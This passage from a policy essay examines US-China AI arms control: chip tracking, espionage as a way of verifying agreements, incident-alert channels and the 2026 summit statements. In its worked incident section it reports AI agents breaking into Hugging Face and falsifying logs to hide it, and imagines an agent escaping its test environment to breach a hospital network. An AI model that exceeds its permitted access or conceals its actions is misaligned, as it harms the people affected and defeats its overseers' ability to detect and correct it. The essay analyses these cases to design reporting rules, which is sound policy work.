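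Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*. Days later its security chief, David Reber, argued that a built-in off switch would also help hackers. In August, Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials had urged companies to avoid the H20, and Reuters reported that American officials had secretly put trackers in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers. The trackers were in the packaging or the servers, not in Nvidia's chips.

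No public evidence shows that the H20 contained a hidden tracker or off switch. A bill to require location checks is weak evidence that chips already have them. But the bill and the trackers in the shipments gave Beijing good reason to think Washington wanted to track American chips after they were sold.

In December 2025 Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips, and confirmed to Reuters that it could show which country the chips were in. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, still objected in March 2026 that the bill's requirements were new, untested and possibly unworkable. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could comply. Nvidia did not confirm his account, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un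 congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). The bill allows site visits or sworn statements instead of signals from the chip.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act in 2026. The bill would require chipmakers to report credible signs of diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the bill was part of the Senate's version of the annual defence act by November, after the scandal over Jensen Huang had increased support for tighter controls.

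On 30 November Nvidia said it would require some specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that would let the Commerce Department audit which chips they had and where. The tool already covered more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. This is a much larger trial of location checks than treaty researchers could arrange, but smugglers have more reason than cloud companies to attack the system. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* called Nvidia's new openness to export limits a notable shift.

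Congress was still considering the bill on 3 December. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, gave at least a couple of the pending chip measures up to a 65% chance of passing, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

The Chip Security Act would locate chips but not disable them. Infobae reported that Foster plans to go further in 2027 with a bill requiring advanced chips to verify a licence before they connect. Washington might then be able to disable a chip by withholding its licence, which is close to what the Chinese regulator alleged in 2025.

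Beijing would find location checks easier to accept if they applied to both countries. Under the American plans, the Commerce Department receives the results and uses them to keep chips out of China. Under an agreement, the results could go to both governments or to a neutral body, and the checks would have to cover Chinese chips as well as Nvidia's. The parties would also have to decide whether to include an off switch. The MIRI draft allows one that its executive council would jointly control. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of such a switch, but Beijing would probably still worry about a secret way around that rule.

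### Spying as a way of checking

Spying can also support agreements, because a government that can check compliance itself has less need to trust its rival or send inspectors. It can also calm unfounded fears. Around 1960, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped persuade American intelligence that the Soviets had no more than about 25.

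The United States and the Soviet Union later wrote this kind of watching into their treaties. In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, they promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means of verification. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty did not allow one. Moscow at first denied the violation but admitted it in 1989.

Intelligence agencies might be the best hope of finding a small hidden AI site, because they don't need the host country's permission. They could intercept messages about a secret training run or recruit someone who works on it. Baker and colleagues include national intelligence among their six methods, but warn that it is more adversarial than the others and that third parties may struggle to confirm its findings.

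A country can photograph a rival's missiles by satellite without being able to steal them, but a hacker who breaks into an AI laboratory to see what it is training may also be able to copy the model. If the laboratory discovers the intrusion, it can't tell whether the hacker came to check compliance or steal the model's weights, so it has to assume theft. The security that laboratories need against thieves also keeps out spies who only want to check compliance.

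The MIRI draft does not resolve this. Its definition of national technical means includes cyber capabilities, and each party promises not to interfere with the other's use of them as long as that use complies with international law. But governments disagree about what international law allows in cyber espionage. A broad reading of the promise might forbid a laboratory from removing a foreign hacker from its network if the hacker claimed to be checking compliance, which no government with frontier laboratories is likely to accept.

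As with accusations of hacking, a government that publishes its evidence of a hidden site could lose its source. The usual solution is to use intelligence to decide where to look and have inspectors confirm what is there, but this works only if the country lets them in. In 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency, using satellite images from the United States, asked to inspect two suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

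An agreement could protect satellite photography and heat measurements of data centres from interference, and treat unauthorised entry into a laboratory's computers as a hostile act whatever its purpose. Governments would then give up a recognised right to some of the best information about small sites, which satellites miss.

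## Choosing a first agreement: incident alerts and other narrow promises

Some of the tools needed for a limit on frontier training are still years away, and neither Washington nor Beijing wants such a limit now. In the meantime, the two governments can make narrower promises that would do little harm if broken. By the earlier rule, a state keeps an agreement when *p* × *r* × *L* is greater than *g*. If cheating gains the state almost nothing, *g* is small, so even poor detection and hesitant punishment may be enough.

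The United States and the Soviet Union began this way. They set up a hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1971 they promised to tell each other immediately about any nuclear weapons accident that might start a war. Neither side gave up any weapons, so neither risked much by trusting the other.

### Five promises, from easiest to hardest

| Promise | What a state gives up | What the other side can check |
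|---|---|---|
| Incident alerts | Some pride and some technical detail | Whether a warning came for an intrusion it found itself |
| Shared testing methods | Knowledge of which dangers it can detect | Whether the methods work, but not whether the rival uses them |
| Keeping dangerous models from terrorists and criminals | For China, publishing its strongest weights; for the United States, some customers | Public releases, but not how companies screen customers |
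| Human control of weapons | Almost nothing for nuclear weapons, possibly speed in battle for others | Almost nothing |
| Not hacking each other's laboratories | Its best information about the rival's progress | Only the break-ins it discovers |

An agreement on incident alerts should come first because the victim often has its own evidence of an incident. If a Chinese AI agent breaks into an American bank and the bank notices, Washington knows whether Beijing warned it. A government could still hide an accident that never left the laboratory, but it would gain little except avoiding embarrassment.

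The two sides would give up almost as little by sharing test methods, as long as they exchange procedures and not the answers to questions about weapons. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) suggests starting with three dangers: help with hacking, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and unreliable answers or code that could badly damage infrastructure. The United States could try out Chinese methods on Chinese models, because most of those models have public weights. China couldn't do the same with closed American models, so it would have to take more on trust.

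Both governments want to keep dangerous models from terrorists, but restricting access would hurt their companies' business unequally. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found previously unknown software flaws. It kept the model from the public but shared it through Project Glasswing so that selected organisations could strengthen their defences. The project has grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries. None of them is Chinese, and MacCarthy and Schonander report that Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. A Chinese company that depends on publishing its weights would lose much more by holding back a model than an American company, which can still sell access to selected customers.

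MacCarthy and Schonander therefore advise Washington not to use safety talks to press China to give up open models. Beijing would see this as containment, and the Trump administration itself encourages American companies to publish models. MacCarthy and Schonander would rather the two countries work together on making safeguards harder to remove from open models, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. This research is sensible, but until it succeeds, it won't stop a terrorist from misusing a published model.

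A promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons is easy to make because neither government wants a machine to decide to launch them. For other weapons, the same promise could slow an army down. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. He warned that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions people must make. Even an officer who approves a new target every ten seconds is technically involved in the decision, and a rival couldn't tell from outside how much thought he gives each one.

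A promise not to hack laboratories comes last, although it would address the most damaging suspicion. Each government would give up valuable intelligence without knowing whether the other had done the same, since a successful theft of weights may leave no trace. Governments would give up less by promising not to damage or secretly alter each other's models, because they could still spy. Victims are also more likely to notice sabotage than copying, but they would still have to guess whether an intruder meant to copy the model or change it.

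### What the two governments have agreed since 2024

On 16 November 2024, at a summit in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither country made its restraint depend on the other's. Each already thought the policy wise, so they negotiated only when and where to announce it. The statement therefore needed no checks, but it probably changed little about what either country would have done.

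After Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep AI models from non-state actors, and on 19 May Chinese spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the leaders had agreed to an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators said during the summer that Washington wanted the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand.

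Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed AI during trade talks in New York on 20 September. eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026) reported that they considered a communication channel for AI concerns. According to the Arabic news site Arab48, Bessent said the channel should cover uncontrolled behaviour by AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups.

Trump and Xi approved the dialogue and the channel in Washington that week, but their governments published separate accounts instead of one signed text. The American wording below comes from the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and the Chinese wording from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

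| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Purpose of the channel | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |
| Name of the technology | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | No agreement on a name mentioned |

Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. His administration uses the term for AI in general, so for now the difference is mostly one of wording. But researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so a government that wanted to avoid sending a warning could say that no such system exists yet. The two sides could close this loophole if they defined an incident by what happened, such as an automated system entering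 a computer network without permission, rather than by the technology's name.

The leaders also described the purpose of their talks differently. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, while Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Afterwards, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the leaders had agreed to use the dialogue well and jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). His ministry's list of outcomes mentions an exchange of views but does not mention jointly preventing misuse.

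Neither text specifies which incidents call for a warning. Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. By mid-November, officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The armed forces separately agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". An incident with a military AI system could end up covered by neither arrangement unless someone decides which one applies.

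### What happened in Shenzhen

Expectations for November were fairly specific. In his speech of 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange testing methods. ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026) reported the speech to Chinese readers with "super intelligence" in quotation marks.

Trump and Xi met on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same interview, he said AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved, AsiaOne reported. A rule on any military decision would cover a drone choosing a single target, while a rule on major operations might require only that a general approve the attack as a whole. With no written text, nobody can tell which the leaders meant,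 or whether they discussed the difference.

The Chinese account is less specific. According to Global Times (2026), which relied on Xinhua, Xi said the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The account doesn't mention military decisions. Beijing may well agree with Bessent's version, but it has not publicly committed to it.

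The follow-up meeting on AI does not appear to have taken place. The Free Press Journal, citing the South China Morning Post, reported in December that Bessent and He seemed not to have met on the subject in Shenzhen and that the status of both the dialogue and the channel was unclear. Officials may have met without announcing it. The Korea Times had assumed in September that the promised exchange would be the leaders' own meeting. If so, the governments formally kept their word, since Xi raised AI safety with Trump. But Bessent had expected an exchange of testing methods, and the two presidents only talked briefly about AI among many other things.

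The next opportunity is the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump told Fox News that Xi would attend and meet him there, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). But in early December he told reporters only that China would be represented in some way (RMF24's *Nie chcieliśmy spotkania z Putinem. Czy pojawi się na szczycie G20?*).

A meeting with Xi would suit the American plans. In July, Patrick reported in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (2026) that, according to his sources, the United States had thinned out the G20's agenda. But Trump and Xi still have to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce, so AI may again get little of their time. A named office for the channel and a date for the first test message would be better signs of progress than another statement about human control.

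### One incident, step by step

AI agents have already broken into real networks. According to VOA, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models penetrated the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide the intrusion by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health-data portal. It is easy to imagine an American company's agent entering a hospital's network in Chengdu.

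Suppose the company is testing how well the agent finds flaws in a simulated network. A mistake in the setup leaves the agent connected to the internet. The agent finds a reused password, enters the hospital's system, copies a file of staff accounts and slows down the appointment software. Nobody at the company told it to do any of this.

A company might find an intrusion in its own logs, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face falsified theirs. That attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't find out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Under a rule requiring a warning within 24 hours of learning about the incident, OpenAI could have waited until 21 July, ten days after the attack began. A better rule would also require a preliminary warning as soon as a company notices that an agent has left its test environment, even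 if it doesn't yet know where the agent went.

The company has reasons not to report the incident, because the hospital might sue and customers might leave, so the law would have to require a report. Existing rules would not work well here. Since January 2026, a California law has given large developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The reports go to the state's emergency office, not to the federal government, and a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 give most network operators four hours to report a serious cyber incident. The Chinese government could therefore hear from the hospital long before the US government heard from the company.

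American officials must then decide whether the incident is serious enough to report. If the trigger were an agent gaining unauthorised access, which Triolo considers likely, they would have to send an alert as soon as the agent logged in. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that the two sides would probably focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an attack that shuts down a hospital. By that standard, a slow appointment system would probably not count. At the forum in Hong Kong in December, Gong Ke urged the two governments to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report.

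A low threshold can also produce many false alerts. Suppose American companies report 1,000 incidents a year, and ten of them affect China. If officials recognise nine of the ten but wrongly forward 5% of the rest, Beijing gets about 59 alerts, and only 15% of them concern incidents that affected China. Its staff would soon stop reading them carefully. The two sides could send a routine notice for any confirmed entry and make an urgent call when an incident threatens lives or essential services. Melanie Sisson of Brookings adds that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

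To be useful, the alert has to give the hospital the time the agent entered, the internet addresses it used, a list of what it copied or changed, and a way to shut it out. That may mean revealing the flaw the agent exploited. If the same flaw exists in American hospitals, Chinese intelligence could use it before anyone repaired it. Washington could ask the software's maker to prepare a repair before sending the alert, but the hospital would remain exposed until then. The alert need not describe the model's abilities or how the company trains it.

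Officials in Beijing would have good reason to suspect espionage. The traffic came from the United States, the intruder copied staff accounts, and the logs might contain signs of attempts to hide. A large hospital also treats officials and army officers, whose records would interest any intelligence service. China has accused the NSA of breaking into its national time centre, and Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 showed that spies can have an AI model do most of the work of an intrusion. Americans could claim that the agent acted on its own, but a spy agency that had been caught might claim the same.

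The timing of the warning would make the most difference. Suppose Beijing starts with even odds between an accident and espionage. A warning that arrives before the hospital has noticed anything is strong evidence of an accident, because undiscovered spies rarely give themselves away. If Washington would send one after 60% of accidents and 5% of spying operations, receiving it should make Beijing about 92% sure it was an accident. If Beijing complains first, Washington might admit to a stray agent after 80% of accidents, but also claim one as cover after 60% of spying operations. An admission would then raise Beijing's estimate only to 57%, and silence would lower it to 33%. These numbers are invented, but a late alert will always be weaker evidence of an accident if spies can use it as an excuse.

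Beijing would probably ask for the agent's records. The company could share just the records of what the agent did on the hospital's network, and the hospital could compare them with its own. A match would support the American account without exposing the rest of the experiment. It would not rule out that someone had ordered the intrusion, so some suspicion would remain.

The channel would work less well in the other direction. American laboratories run most of their closed models on computers they control, so they can look for a stray agent. The developer of a Chinese open model can't do this for copies that other people run, and may never learn that one has broken into a hospital's network in Ohio. Even if both governments were honest, American companies might report more incidents than Chinese ones. Members of Congress could mistake this for Chinese cheating unless the two governments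 explained the difference in advance.

They could also practise before a real incident. Washington and Moscow have tested their hotline regularly since the 1960s, and American and Chinese officials rehearsed cyber incidents together after their 2015 promise on hacking. A monthly test message would show how quickly each side answers. If Beijing stopped answering during a quarrel over Taiwan, as it has with military calls, Washington would learn before an emergency that the channel was unreliable.

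### How ambitious the talks should be

Commentators disagree about what the dialogue should aim for. McGuire, the former National Security Council official, wants safety agreements that would probably restrain China's AI development somewhat and place "modest constraints" on American capabilities. Triolo thinks arms control is out of reach but hopes both governments can manage crises by defining "red lines" for AI-enabled hacking, biological risks, military escalation, model theft and use by third parties. MacCarthy and Schonander consider even that too ambitious for the next phase. They want government experts to meet regularly and exchange methods without negotiating.

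McGuire's aim would reduce the danger most but be the hardest to achieve. He also wants tighter export controls and would keep them out of the safety talks. China would then have to accept limits while Washington worked to widen the American lead, and in return China would get little except American restraint that McGuire himself calls modest.

Some of the red lines Triolo lists would be much harder for the two governments to accept than others. They could easily agree that terrorists must not get help with a biological weapon, but a red line on model theft would require them to stop some of the spying they value most. Red lines also mean little unless each side knows how the other will respond. They could still be useful in a crisis if they specified which events an officer should report upwards at once.

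MacCarthy and Schonander prefer what Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls "parallel" action. Each country tests models and takes precautions because it thinks them worthwhile, not in exchange for concessions, and tells the other what it has learned. This would protect the talks from the quarrel over export controls that dominated the Geneva meeting of 2024, provided both governments sent the right people. MacCarthy and Schonander mention a rumour that Beijing might send Cai Qi, one of the seven men on the Communist Party's top committee. Triolo says sending someone so senior would help only if both sides also brought experts in hacking, AI and intelligence.

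However, exchanging methods alone could not produce the incident channel, because the governments have to agree on when one must warn the other, which requires a small negotiation. MacCarthy and Schonander allow for this when they suggest "perhaps" adding a commitment to make contact between meetings if something urgent happens. The most workable plan is probably to negotiate the alerts and keep the work on testing as an exchange. Red lines could follow once officials had handled some real incidents together.

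### Whether narrow talks replace real limits

Some people who want much stronger action think there is no time for such small steps. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, has called for Congress to urgently pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, adding that it "can't wait until 2027", according to VOA. A hotline would warn China about a runaway agent but would not stop a company from building a more dangerous one. It could also reduce the pressure for limits on AI. Trump said in Shenzhen that he opposes any "globalist regulation" of AI but that "we have to watch it", and an incident channel lets him say he is watching AI without restricting anyone.

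The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made a more general version of this objection in 1996. They argued that states keep most of their treaties because the treaties require little more than the states would have done anyway. The 2024 nuclear statement fits that description well, so the two countries' compliance with it is weak evidence that either would comply with a limit on training.

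Defenders of narrow talks reply that the talks create things governments would need to verify a limit on training. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need to be in the habit of talking before a crisis happens. To run an incident channel, each government would also have to agree with the other on definitions, hire people who understand accident reports, and make its companies file them. Inspectors checking a limit on training would depend on the same reporting laws and much of the same staff.

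The Cold War offers some support for this reply. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices that exchanged notices about missile launches and other military matters. When the two countries later signed treaties limiting their missiles, they used these offices to send the required notifications. Under the New START treaty alone, the United States and Russia exchanged more than 25,000 notifications. The offices made the treaties easier to carry out, but they didn't cause them, since leaders in both countries already wanted cuts.

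The American record with China is less encouraging. In 1998 the two countries' defence ministries agreed to hold regular talks on safety at sea and in the air. Three years later a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, killing the Chinese pilot, and China held the American crew for 11 days. The talks continued for years without leading to any limit on either country's forces. Regular meetings can become a routine that officials keep up for its own sake.

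Whether an AI dialogue goes the same way depends partly on what the governments include in it. They would learn little about training from an alert system that covers only damage abroad. If companies also had to tell their own governments before starting a very large training run, and the governments sent each other a brief notice, officials would gain practice with the information needed for a limit on training. These notices would reveal something about each country's progress, so governments would be giving away more than they would with incident alerts. But neither side would have to slow its AI development, and each could compare the notices it received with its satellite images and other intelligence.
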